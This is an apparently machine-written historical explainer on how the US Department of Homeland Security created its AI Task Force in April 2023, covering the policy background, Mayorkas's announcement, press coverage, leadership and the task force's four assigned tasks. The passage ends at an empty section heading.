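# The Founding of the DHS Artificial Intelligence Task Force, April 2023

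## What was DHS doing about AI before April 2023?

When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created its first Artificial Intelligence Task Force (AITF) in April 2023, it had been running AI systems since at least 2020. It also had a written strategy for them, and Congress had given it a deadline for writing rules. Alejandro Mayorkas, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the memo creating the task force on 20 April and announced it the next day in a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute. Within a month, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2023) wrote to ask him how the task force would fit with the government's other work on AI.

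### The department and its Secretary

Congress formed DHS after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by merging 22 federal agencies. Its operating agencies, which it calls components, do very different jobs. Customs and Border Protection inspects people and goods at the ports of entry and patrols the land between them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement makes arrests inside the country, and Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications for permanent residence, asylum and naturalisation. The Transportation Security Administration screens air passengers, the Federal Emergency Management Agency responds to disasters, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public bodies protect their networks. The Coast Guard and the Secret Service are also components.

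Eric Hysen, DHS's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that the department interacts with more people every day than any other federal agency (*How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, 2023). Many of them are travellers passing through an airport, a seaport or a land crossing. An AI error rate that looks small in a trial can therefore affect many people once officers use the tool at a checkpoint, and few of those people have an alternative.

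The Secretary has authority over all the components, but each has its own head and its own technology, so a common position on AI has to come from headquarters. Several headquarters offices have an interest in that position: the chief information officer, the privacy office, the office for civil rights and civil liberties, and the Science and Technology Directorate, which does research and development. Mayorkas already knew the department well when he became Secretary in February 2021, having run Citizenship and Immigration Services and served as deputy secretary under President Obama.

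### Policy from 2019 to 2021

The Secretary can also call on the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders that cannot carry out its own advice. Its members come from state and local government, the emergency services, business and universities, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* page, which lists a final report on AI and machine learning from November 2019. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from data.) A subcommittee on emerging technologies produced the report. Its chair was Thad Allen, a former head of the Coast Guard, and its vice chair was Cathy Lanier, a former Washington police chief who by then ran security for the National Football League, according to Defense Daily. AI had no special rank among the technologies the council was watching. The same subcommittee reported on drones, 3D printing and biotechnology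 in February 2020 and on quantum information science that November.

AI became a higher priority at the end of 2020. On 3 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). The order set nine principles for federal AI outside defence and national security, requiring it to be lawful, purposeful, accurate, secure, understandable to experts, traceable to responsible people, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable.

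Principles at that level of generality do not bind anyone very tightly. The part of the order with teeth was a procedure:

- Each agency had 30 days to name an official responsible for applying the principles.
- A council of federal chief information officers had 60 days to settle a common format for listing uses of AI.
- Each agency then had 180 days to list its own uses, current and planned, and had to repeat the exercise every year.
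- Within 120 days of finishing the list, the agency had to plan how to bring any offending system into line, or else retire it.

The inventories covered only uses that were neither classified nor sensitive, and the order excluded national security systems, research and development, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. Agencies could also withhold sensitive law enforcement information. Because DHS polices borders and investigates crime, these exemptions could cover a fair amount of the work that civil liberties groups most wanted to see.

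On the same day, DHS issued its own *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), which has five goals: to assess how AI would affect homeland security, invest in the department's own capabilities, reduce the risks, build a skilled workforce, and win public trust. The strategy describes AI as a tool for both the department and its enemies. Officials expected AI to help secure the border, catch criminals and defend networks. They also thought DHS would have to counter threats such as AI-assisted break-ins to computer networks, misinformation campaigns and deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. This two-sided view predated ChatGPT, and Mayorkas would describe AI in much the same way in 2023.

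In the strategy, DHS acknowledged that its AI systems, already used in cybersecurity, investigations and routine operations, ran "in the absence of a unified, enterprise-level strategic approach". It proposed an AI Coordination and Advisory Council of internal experts, which would support the components as they adopted AI and consider legal, privacy and civil rights questions. An implementation plan would assign roles and dates, the policy office would report progress to the Secretary every year, and the strategy would be reviewed in 2024. DHS also planned a survey to find out which employees knew about AI, which suggests that headquarters did not already have a list of them.

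Nearly all of these commitments are in the future tense, so the document is good evidence of what headquarters wanted in December 2020 but much weaker evidence of what the components later did. It does show that the 2023 AI Task Force was at least the second internal AI body DHS had described in writing, and that officials had identified the lack of coordination more than two years before Mayorkas signed his memo.

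Two smaller pieces of work followed in 2021, the first full year of the Biden administration. In August, DHS's research arm published the *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* (2021), in which its leaders called AI "a revolutionary capability". That summer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was collecting views on how organisations should manage the risks of AI. NIST (2021) wanted them for a voluntary framework for developers, users and evaluators, and extended the deadline for responses to 15 September. DHS responded, and NIST posted the department's 2020 strategy with the replies. NIST published the finished framework in January 2023.

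### The duty to write an AI policy

By then DHS also had a legal obligation under the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. Congress regularly adds measures on other subjects to this annual statute, which sets policy for the armed forces. Most of the AI act's provisions apply to the White House budget office or federal agencies in general, but subsection 7224(b) applies specifically to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

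The Act, as printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title, gave the Secretary 180 days from enactment to "issue policies and procedures for the Department" on the acquisition and use of AI, and on the risks and impacts of AI systems, including the data behind them. In addressing those risks and impacts, DHS had to ensure "full consideration" of the effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and of security against misuse, degradation or sabotage. The Act required the department's heads of procurement, information technology, privacy, and civil rights and liberties to take part in the drafting. The privacy and civil rights heads also had to tell Congress if they needed more staff or money for the job.

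The 180-day deadline, counted from 23 December 2022, was 21 June 2023, 62 days after Mayorkas signed the memo on the AI Task Force.

The Act meant that senior DHS officials would be working on AI in the first half of 2023, whatever happened in the news. Its text alone does not show that the deadline produced the task force. Congress asked for policies and procedures rather than a new body, and four existing officials could have met the requirement without one. The subsection bans no particular use of AI and sets no penalty for lateness.

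In the same Act, Congress put a version of the 2020 executive order's yearly inventories into law for five years. It also told the department's inspector general to determine what training auditors would need to understand AI. It exempted the intelligence agencies, which by law include DHS's own intelligence analysts.

The Act became law just over three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, but its vocabulary reflects the period before. U.S. Code definitions in the Act refer to data systems and "dynamic or static machine learning algorithms". These terms are broad enough to cover a chatbot, but no provision is aimed at software that writes text or makes pictures on request, which was about to become the focus of public attention.

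### After ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, drafts documents and writes computer code. It was many people's first direct experience of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Within a few months, Congress was discussing ChatGPT.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees DHS, held a hearing on AI on 8 March 2023, transcribed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that ChatGPT and deepfakes could produce convincing falsehoods and, in the worst case, "widespread panic and fear". He also raised older concerns about biased results, systems that their own designers could not fully explain, lost jobs, and American organizations having to buy AI from China. He said he had passed laws in the previous Congress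 on the government's own use of AI, including safeguards for procurement.

Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in as the senior Republican at the hearing, gave up his opening statement to read from written testimony by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, whom Peters had declined to hear by video link. Peterson reported that ChatGPT had scored 1020 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and predicted deepfakes on the eve of elections. But he mainly feared the state. He wanted surveillance cameras banned and argued that machines should never have the authority to ticket, try or punish people. Johnson then said that Republicans would not attend, to protest the treatment of their witness. The dispute was over procedure. Peters and Peterson both thought the technology was moving fast and that deepfakes were dangerous, though a department that screens travellers and watches borders would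 have found Peterson's remedies much harder to accept.

Two weeks later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter mainly addressed developers and had little to do with how a government department should buy or use software, but it meant that prominent people were now publicly proposing a halt to frontier AI development.

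The executive branch moved more cautiously. In April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on communications policy, asked for public comment on AI accountability, meaning audits and other ways of checking that a system does what its maker says. It planned to use the comments in a report that would help make federal AI policy "cohesive and comprehensive". Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who signed the House Oversight Committee letter to Mayorkas in May, described the Commerce study, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022, and a pending order on technology investment in China as "disjointed directives". DHS had made a similar complaint about itself in 2020.

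### The testimony of 28 March 2023

Mayorkas spoke about AI in the Senate between the open letter and the Commerce request, at the Judiciary Committee's annual oversight hearing on DHS. AI was a secondary topic. Senators of both parties wanted to talk about fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind much of the rise in American overdose deaths, and TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

AI first came up in connection with fentanyl. Mayorkas was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in the fiscal 2024 budget for border technology, including scanners that let officers look inside vehicles and cargo without opening them. He said DHS was exploring AI as "a force multiplier for our incredible border patrol agents", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, using a military term for anything that lets the same number of people do more. The role he described was fairly modest. Machines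 would take over some of the "more mundane tasks" so that officers could do other work. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had made a similar case for motion detectors and aerial surveillance.

Mayorkas said AI was an opportunity for good, but "in the wrong hands, it can be a weapon". Nextgov's *'New Threats' to National Security Are Created by Emerging Tech* (2023) reports that he also said the country had to build defences against it, and places the remark among his warnings about new technology in general. He gave much more detail about drones, describing how they could carry out attacks, disrupt airports and smuggle drugs, and he asked Congress to extend and expand the department's legal powers to counter them. Neither outlet reports a comparable request for new powers to counter AI threats, or an example of an AI attack that had already happened.

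Mayorkas most likely used "exploring" to describe particular uses of AI, in scanning for fentanyl and relieving border agents, and not DHS as a whole, since the department's own strategy had described AI systems in operation more than two years earlier. His testimony suggests that he was focused that spring on a concrete use for AI at the border and a general worry about its misuse. He had already taken one step to address misuse. MeriTalk reported that he had asked the Advisory Council for advice on the challenges and security concerns that AI presented. Neither account of the hearing mentions plans for a task force inside the department, though he signed the memo creating one 23 days later.

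## What did Mayorkas announce, and what reasons did he give?

In a "State of the Homeland" address in Washington on 21 April 2023, Mayorkas announced the AI Task Force and a 90-day review of threats from China. A day earlier he had sent Congress the Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, a legally required statement of priorities that DHS had last issued in 2014, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. He spent most of the speech taking stock of the department twenty years after it opened. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023), AI takes up the opening and a few paragraphs near the end.

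### A chatbot's answer and the threats of 2023

Mayorkas began by describing how he had asked a generative AI model, which he did not name, to sum up in one sentence how threats to the homeland had evolved over twenty years. Within seconds, it described a shift from counterterrorism to a wider set of challenges that included cyberattacks, domestic extremism and COVID-19. Mayorkas called this straightforward. He said AI fascinated him, but that he worried about its errors, its effect on "our humanity", and what an adversary might do with it. He said AI was entering people's lives in "uncharted and basically unmanaged fashion".

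The chatbot's sentence was reasonable but bland, and it mentioned neither China nor AI, the subjects of his two announcements. It was more effective as a demonstration of a tool that anyone in the room could now use. Mayorkas said that only about six months earlier, chatbots had been available only to a few people in Silicon Valley and universities. He said about 100 million users a month were now asking them for anything from recipes to scientific analysis. He gave no source for the figure, and ChatGPT had been public for less than five months.

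The number shows how fast the technology had spread, but Mayorkas did not explain how that spread created danger. SC Magazine's *DHS announces AI task force, security sprint on China-related threats* explains the connection. Security researchers were warning that systems like ChatGPT could let less skilled people carry out cyberattacks, and could produce disinformation and phishing messages (which trick people into handing over passwords or money) in bulk, each tailored to its target.

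After discussing chatbots, Mayorkas asked how the growth of internet technology in general would affect the country's safety over the next twenty years. He first reviewed how the terrorist threat had changed over the previous twenty. DHS began as a defence against foreign terrorists trying to enter the United States. Over the following decade, officials came to worry about people already in the country who had been radicalised by foreign ideologies. By 2023, he said, the most lethal terrorist threat came from lone offenders and small groups with a wide range of grievances.

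Much of his list had nothing to do with terrorism. He talked about wildfires, the pandemic and mass migration, and gave figures for three problems in particular:

- Overdose deaths, which he attributed to fentanyl, had risen from 46,802 in 2018 to 71,238 in 2021.
- The national clearing house for child sexual abuse material had received over 32 million tips in 2022, covering more than 88 million images and videos.
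- Some 14.4 billion devices were now connected to the internet, from doorbells to fuel pipelines, and attackers had shown that they could disrupt petrol supplies, hospitals and schools.

DHS later assigned the task force work on all three problems. They were well under way before ChatGPT, and all of them involve high volume. No team of investigators can look through 88 million images and videos by hand, for example. These problems were arguably a better reason to create the task force than ChatGPT was, although Mayorkas presented them as a history of threats and not as an argument for automation.

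### The 90-day review of China

Mayorkas began his remarks on the future with China, which he called "an especially grave threat to the homeland" that affected all of the department's missions. He said a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would put American civilian infrastructure at risk of a disruptive cyberattack. He had therefore ordered a department-wide "sprint" to assess how the threat would evolve and how DHS could guard against it.

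Security Today's *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2023) lists six subjects for the sprint: critical infrastructure, the fentanyl supply chain, Chinese abuse of the travel system to harass dissidents, harmful economic influence, the Arctic and Indo-Pacific, and information sharing with other governments and companies. Mayorkas ordered the sprint on 20 April, the same day he signed the AI memo, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *A Security Sprint* (2023).

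The China review would last 90 days and end in a report, while the AI Task Force had no announced end date and would report to the Secretary regularly. The review focused on threats China might pose to the United States, and the task force mostly on how DHS could use AI.

The AI task force and the China project both covered fentanyl and infrastructure. But Mayorkas did not accuse China of using AI against the United States, or say that either project would contribute to the other. The Washington Times (2023) made the connection, reporting that the task force would apply AI to some of the China problems, such as fentanyl. The China announcement was also topical because the Justice Department had announced that week the arrest of two New Yorkers whom it accused of running an illegal Chinese police station in Manhattan.

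Margaret Brennan, the CBS journalist who moderated the event, asked whether DHS was planning for war with China. Mayorkas said he would not frame it that way, because the defences would be the same in either case. He also said the work was "not beginning now".

Republicans in Congress thought the review was too short. At the hearing on 23 May, August Pfluger of Texas, who chaired the subcommittee, welcomed it as "an encouraging shift" but called the 90-day timetable "unrealistic", and pointed out that DHS had already published a plan to counter China in January 2021. In written questions, he asked how the sprint would lead to something permanent, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, asked what concrete steps would follow. DHS had not answered either question when the committee published the hearing record. Pfluger's complaint would have applied less to the AI Task Force, which was open-ended,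 although it too had to produce a plan within 60 days.

### AI as a threat and as a tool

Mayorkas's central claim was that AI would "drastically alter the threat landscape and augment the arsenal of tools" that DHS had for dealing with threats. He said the department would lead both in using AI responsibly and in defending against its malicious use.

Mayorkas gave much more detail about using AI than about its malicious use. He said the task force would help officers screen cargo, spot imports made with forced labour, detect fentanyl shipments, track the chemicals used to make the drug, and identify the most important points in the criminal networks involved. On malicious use, he gave no real or hypothetical example of an AI attack and assigned the task force no specific job. He said the duties he listed were only some of the task force's, and the department's announcement added others,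 including a study of AI's effect on the security of infrastructure.

The imbalance probably reflects what DHS was ready to do. It already screened cargo and hunted for fentanyl, so it could try new software on that work fairly soon, but defending against AI-assisted attacks required a clearer idea of what they would look like. In a November interview reported in Axios' *Mayorkas* (2023), Mayorkas said the department's AI work had gone into "hyper-drive" as hackers began to rely more on generative AI.

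Mayorkas also promised that DHS would ensure its own use of AI was "rigorously tested to avoid bias and disparate impact" and "clearly explainable to the people we serve". A system has a disparate impact when it treats one group worse than another, even if nobody intended it to. A cargo or passenger screening tool could do this by wrongly flagging people of one nationality more often than others.

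The second half of the promise, that DHS would explain its AI clearly to the people it serves, built on existing policy. President Trump's 2020 executive order already required federal AI to be understandable to experts, users and others "as appropriate". Mayorkas left out that qualification, which set a demanding standard for a law enforcement agency that may not want a smuggler to know why a scanner picked out a particular lorry. Mayorkas did not say who would do the testing, what error rate would be acceptable, or what an affected traveller could do about a mistake. The promise took up one sentence of the speech, and the text of the announcement in Security Today does not include it.

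### Why he did not wait for the Advisory Council

Mayorkas had already asked the Advisory Council, co-chaired by Jamie Gorelick, to study AI. He set up the task force without waiting for the council's findings because, he said, the pace of technological change and the "pivotal moment" required "that we also act today".

The word "also" indicates that Mayorkas still wanted the council's advice. The task force would start work on its own projects, then review the council's recommendations and carry them out where appropriate. This gave the department a group to handle the advice when it arrived. The disadvantage was that DHS would choose its first projects, and perhaps begin them, before hearing from outsiders about the risks.

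The day before the speech, Mayorkas said it was too soon to tell whether AI's harms would outweigh the good, according to *US Homeland Security chief creating artificial intelligence task force*, a Reuters report by Hesson and Bartz. He said any regulation would have to find a "sweet spot" that provided guardrails without stifling innovation. He also said the task force might investigate malicious uses of AI and ways to defend against them, a more tentative version of what he promised on Friday.

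Mayorkas took this uncertainty as a reason to act before getting advice, though waiting might have been reasonable. He was still defending that choice in March 2024, when he told the New York Times that if a department was not prepared for AI's potential for good and harm, "it will be too late", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Department of Homeland Security First Gov't Agency to Embrace AI*. The argument is strongest for threats, since attackers would not wait for the Advisory Council. It is weaker for cargo screening, where a few months' delay would have done less harm and outside advice on bias might have been useful from the start.

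He did not mention the Advancing American AI Act, whose June deadline would have been an easy reason to give for acting that spring.

### The appeal to the 9/11 Commission

Near the end of the speech, Mayorkas gave a reason specific to DHS. He said the department must never be susceptible to "failures of imagination", which the 9/11 Commission had blamed for the country's inability to piece together the warning signs before the attacks. DHS had to "imagine the otherwise unimaginable". He applied this lesson to all of the department's work, including both new projects.

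The 9/11 Commission's own argument was more specific. Its report's chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Officials had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, a possibility the commission called "imaginable, and imagined". In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists packed a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The exercise ended without a clear resolution. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely. Military planners discarded a scenario in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

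What the government lacked was a routine for testing such ideas and acting on them. The commission therefore wanted to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It described a method with four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify the signs that would give away the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
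4. Build defences, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

This supports Mayorkas's decision to create a body with regular reports and deadlines, which is much more bureaucratic than a call to imagine the unimaginable. It offers less support for the jobs he described in the speech. Using better software to find fentanyl in a lorry, for example, does not require anyone to think like an attacker. The study of infrastructure was closer to the commission's method, and the China review was closer still because it began with an adversary's intentions.

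### Questions from Brennan and Raul

The questions that followed were mostly about other subjects. Mayorkas had spent part of the week facing hostile committees in Congress. Pandemic rules that let officers expel migrants quickly were due to expire on 11 May, and DHS expected more people to cross the border. Brennan raised AI in connection with the border, reminding him that he had called it a potential "force multiplier" for border agents. She asked whether he had a measure of its success or whether these were still "just tabletop exercises".

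Mayorkas offered no measure, but said, "I think we're at a nascent stage of really deploying AI." He added that it was "the dawn of a new age", a phrase he admitted was not his own. DHS had been running AI systems since at least 2020, so he may have meant that it had not yet deployed them widely.

Brennan recalled Mayorkas's earlier remark about relieving agents of mundane tasks. Mayorkas said he would now call those tasks "daily critical work", and that the task force could not be restricted to them. He wanted to "widen that aperture" by talking to experts in the room and elsewhere, because he thought DHS should not decide the task force's scope alone. That scope was therefore still partly open on the day he announced the task force.

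Brennan then asked how the department's technology compared with that of the smuggling cartels. Mayorkas cited a budget request for $305 million in scanners, which would help officers move towards screening every vehicle at the border. He did not mention AI, for which he had no comparable proposal.

Alan Raul, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, asked much more broadly whether the task force would consider "metaphysical issues", including what AI "really means for civilization". He cited the open letter that Elon Musk had signed and an essay by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google head Eric Schmidt about AI systems whose workings even technologists could not explain.

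Mayorkas said the latest issue of the Economist covered AI extensively but that he had not opened it yet. Given the department's to-do list, he said, he would "leave the metaphysics to somebody else." He added, "I think we're going to be operational."

There is a good case for that answer, because DHS did not build advanced AI models or license the companies that did, and a small group of officials with 60 days to write a plan was unlikely to determine the future of civilisation. But Mayorkas had just told the same audience to imagine the unimaginable, and a department that prepares for pandemics and attacks on the power grid cannot easily treat catastrophe as outside its remit.

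Raul had also asked two questions at once, whether AI endangers civilisation and whether anyone can explain an AI system's output, and his word "metaphysical" made both easy to dismiss. The first may lie outside a border agency's expertise. Mayorkas did not address the second, although it is a practical matter and bore directly on the promise he had made that morning. If engineers cannot say why a model flagged a shipment, an officer will struggle to explain the flag to the importer.

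### How the press reported it

Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* described the task force as "focused solely on combating negative repercussions" of AI. MeriTalk also opened by saying the task force would examine negative repercussions. But both then listed examples that were mostly uses of AI, such as finding fentanyl and helping victims of child abuse.

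The US government broadcaster VOA presented both projects as responses to growing threats, and reported that Mayorkas had called the threat from AI "no less critical" than the one from China. In the transcript, he called China an especially grave threat but did not compare the threat from AI with it.

Other reporters led with the uses of AI. Fox News' *Mayorkas launches task force to explore how AI can help detect fentanyl* began with drug shipments and cargo, and noted that DHS had offered few specific ideas for securing the south-western border. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Mayorkas deploys artificial intelligence to assist with border security* (2023) overstated the news, since Mayorkas was announcing a group to explore such uses and had told Brennan that deployment was at an early stage. The article's opening was more careful, and covered both the harm AI could do and the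 ways the country could use it. CyberScoop's *Homeland Security chief Mayorkas announces 90-day China sprint and AI task force* treated China as the main news and described the task force as a way to bring AI into the department's work.

The reports that stressed harm had some basis in what DHS had said. The department announced both projects as ways "to combat evolving threats", and Mayorkas opened with his worries about AI and promised to defend the country against its misuse. A reporter working from the first paragraph of the announcement could easily conclude that the threat was AI. But "solely" was wrong, and these accounts gave readers a poor idea of what the task force's staff would work on.

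The reports that emphasized the department's use of AI described the task force's work more accurately. Mayorkas said in the speech that the task force would "drive specific applications of AI", and both of his examples were applications. But readers of those reports could miss the defensive half of his argument, including his reason for hurrying. SC Magazine came closest to covering the whole speech. It reported that the task force would guide the department's adoption of AI and also examine how defenders and attackers might use the technology.

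## Who ran the task force, and what was it told to do?

Mayorkas put two headquarters officials in charge of the task force, Under Secretary for Science and Technology Dimitri Kusnezov and Chief Information Officer Eric Hysen. They had a year to carry out four tasks and a few weeks to write a plan. Most of the published detail about the memo comes from trade newsletters, a law firm and a letter from Congress, which differ mainly on the deadline for the plan.

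### The two chairs

Kusnezov is a theoretical nuclear physicist with a doctorate from Princeton. He came from the Department of Energy, where he had been Deputy Under Secretary for AI and technology and had created an AI office, according to *Dimitri Kusnezov*, a CV published by Japan's science and technology agency. He had also been chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. HSToday reports that at DHS he was the Secretary's science adviser and ran research, testing and evaluation for the department's components and for first responders around the country.

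Hysen's job was closer to daily operations. As chief information officer, he oversaw the department's technology and had some legal authority over how it bought and secured its systems. In written testimony in September 2023, he treated AI governance as an extension of that work, since more and more of the department's ordinary software would contain AI.

Together, the chairs' offices could handle most of the work of developing and introducing a new tool. Kusnezov's directorate could develop a model to detect drugs in vehicle scans and measure how often it was wrong, but it had no checkpoints where the model could be used. Hysen's office was not a research organisation, but it could get software approved and connected to the department's systems. A DHS directive on face recognition later in 2023 shows how this division of work could operate. According to HSToday, Kusnezov was responsible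 for the accuracy measures and testing procedures, while the chief information officer and the head of the component that wanted a technology jointly approved it for use.

Neither Kusnezov nor Hysen ran a component, though. The officers who would use a cargo-screening model work for Customs and Border Protection, whose head reports to Secretary Mayorkas, not to either chair. They needed the component's cooperation or Mayorkas's backing to change what happened at a port.

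Another official, Joel Meyer, seems to have done much of the work of setting up the task force. He was a deputy assistant secretary in the department's strategy and policy office. CSET's *Joel Meyer*, a profile from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, credits him with having "implemented the department's first AI task force", and Domino Data Lab's *Unlocking AI in the public sector* (2024), a software company's podcast page, describes him as driving its creation. Profiles like these tend to be generous to their subjects, so it is hard to know how much of the credit is his. But Meyer also led the Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, which Mayorkas sent to Congress on the day he signed the memo. The idea for the task force may well have come from the strategy staff rather than from either chair.

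### Term, reporting and deadlines

Mayorkas set the task force up for one year, with a possible extension, according to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*. He had not announced an end date in his speech. Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Seeks Establishment of Internal Task Force Governing AI Use* reports that the chairs could decide how the task force would work and choose their own support staff.

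None of these accounts mentions new funding. The Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)* identifies a $5 million change in the department's fiscal 2025 budget that names the task force. That fiscal year began in October 2024, after the original one-year term had ended. In its first year, the task force probably relied on staff and money from existing offices.

The task force reported directly to Mayorkas. According to Security Magazine, its chairs, Kusnezov and Hysen, had to update him regularly on its work and on AI efforts across DHS. The second duty went well beyond the four tasks because it required them to know what every component was doing with AI. They also had to review the Advisory Council's advice when it arrived.

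Their first product was to be a concept of operations, a planning document that says how a body will work and which milestones it will meet. FEDagent reports that it was due in 45 days, with progress reports on the four tasks every 60 days after that. Other accounts give 60 days for the plan:

- Kasperowicz (2023), covering the announcement for Fox News, wrote that DHS had given the task force 60 days to develop a plan.
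- Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *DHS Looks to Screen Imports, Find Forced Labor Goods with Artificial Intelligence*, a trade law firm's summary, has 60 days for the concept of operations and milestones, followed by regular reports.
- Edwards, in *Alejandro Mayorkas Launches New DHS AI Task Force & 90-Day Departmentwide Sprint*, has both the concept of operations and a progress report due within 60 days.

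Sixty days looks more likely than 45. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg mention a separate 45-day deadline for the report on the China review, and FEDagent could have applied that deadline to the wrong project. But the three accounts that give 60 days are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all rely on the same DHS announcement, and FEDagent gives more detail about the memo than any of them.

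The difference had little practical effect. Counting from 20 April, the plan was due on either 4 June or 19 June, and either way the chairs owed Mayorkas five progress reports by the end of the year. The later date was two days before Congress's deadline for the department's AI policies.

Having a deadline was an improvement on the department's record. Its inspector general later found that DHS had failed to carry out its 2020 AI strategy effectively because it never developed the promised implementation plan, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

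### Members and the Responsible Use Group

Published accounts of the memo name no members of the task force except its chairs and do not give its size. DHS does not appear to have published a full list of members. Hysen called the task force "Department-wide" in his September testimony, which implies that DHS components took part, but he did not say which ones.

In September 2023 DHS announced a separate group, the AI Policy Working Group, to coordinate with the task force and recommend a lasting policy on AI to Mayorkas. HSToday names six officials as responsible for establishing the working group, not as members of the task force: Kusnezov, Hysen, and the heads of procurement, privacy, civil rights, and strategy and policy.

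The Responsible Use Group is the best-documented part of the task force's structure. In a press release on 14 September 2023, DHS described it as a broad range of people from inside the department, led by the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, who would "govern AITF projects". The group was to assess each project's risks to individual rights, suggest ways to reduce them, and oversee the work. None of the April reports mentions the group, so the chairs may have added it after the task force began work.

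Mayorkas had promised rigorous testing for bias in his speech without saying who would be responsible for it, and the group partly answered that question. It also brought in an office that was not represented among the chairs. Kusnezov and Hysen were both there to get technology working, so someone had to be able to tell them that a project was unfair.

It is less clear that the group could stop a project. The word "govern" suggests that it could, but the duties DHS went on to list were guidance, risk assessment, mitigation and oversight, with no mention of a veto. The members were all insiders. The group also covered only projects that the task force championed, and many of the 41 uses of AI in DHS's public inventory by September 2023 had nothing to do with the task force.

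The civil rights office was also short of resources. Biometric Update reports that when the inspector general audited the department's AI governance, the office still had no formal process for ongoing oversight of AI, and its framework for assessing risks to civil rights was still a draft. These findings concern the office's AI work across DHS, not the Responsible Use Group specifically. But the office led that group, which gives reason to doubt that the reviews were as thorough as the press release suggested.

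### The four tasks

Mayorkas told the task force to use AI in three areas where DHS already had large operations: trade, fentanyl and online child sexual abuse. He also asked it to assess how AI would affect the department's ability to protect critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals.

The trade task, meant to make supply chains more trustworthy, combined two different problems, cargo screening and forced labour. A scanner may reveal a hidden compartment in a container, but it cannot show whether the goods inside were made with forced labour. For that, investigators have to trace suppliers through shipping and company records, which software could help them search.

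The main difficulty with cargo is volume. Hysen testified that if officers had to review every scan of cargo and vehicles before letting them in, they would either slow trade dramatically or need a massive increase in hiring. DHS wanted software to check each scan first for anything unusual, so that officers could spend their time on the riskier shipments.

The fentanyl task extended well beyond the border, covering the supply of chemicals and the criminal networks as well as the shipments. Hysen told the House subcommittee how AI had helped officers find one shipment at San Ysidro, the crossing between Tijuana and San Diego. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day pass through it, and an officer has less than a minute to assess each one. A machine learning model took less than 1.4 seconds to flag a car because of a suspicious pattern in its history of crossings. The officer sent it for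 a closer inspection, and colleagues found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 kilograms of methamphetamine in the rear panels and the petrol tank.

The model in this case used only the record of past crossings, with no image of the drugs or information about the car's contents, so it could also flag people with unusual but innocent travel habits. Hysen said that such referrals had led to 240 drug seizures so far that year. He did not say how many of the cars that officers searched after a model flagged them contained no drugs, and without that number it is impossible to judge how accurate the models were. He credited the models to Customs and Border Protection and did not claim that the task force had played any part.

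For online child sexual abuse, the task force was to add AI to the forensic tools that investigators use to find victims and abusers. Here too, DHS had existing work to build on. In August 2023, its investigators finished Operation Renewed Hope, in which they identified 311 previously unknown victims. They used machine learning to enhance old images, which gave them new leads in cold cases. Hysen did not say how many of the 311 they would have missed without machine learning.

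The infrastructure task is the hardest to define. The task force was to work with government, industry and universities to "assess the impact of AI on the ability to secure critical infrastructure". That could cover attackers using AI to break into a water company's network, defenders using it to spot them, or the company's own AI failing or being tampered with. In September Hysen described the task more narrowly, as looking at "the use of AI to secure critical infrastructure". But he then said the task force was working with CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, to help infrastructure organisations safeguard their own AI and defend themselves against new threats, so in practice the task seems to have included all three.

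DHS also had the least direct control over this task. It could install software at its own checkpoints, but it could only advise the companies that run most of the country's infrastructure, so an assessment was a sensible place to start. However, Mayorkas had opened his speech with warnings about the malicious use of AI, and this was the only one of the four tasks that addressed them directly.

### Lofgren's welcome and Mace's objection

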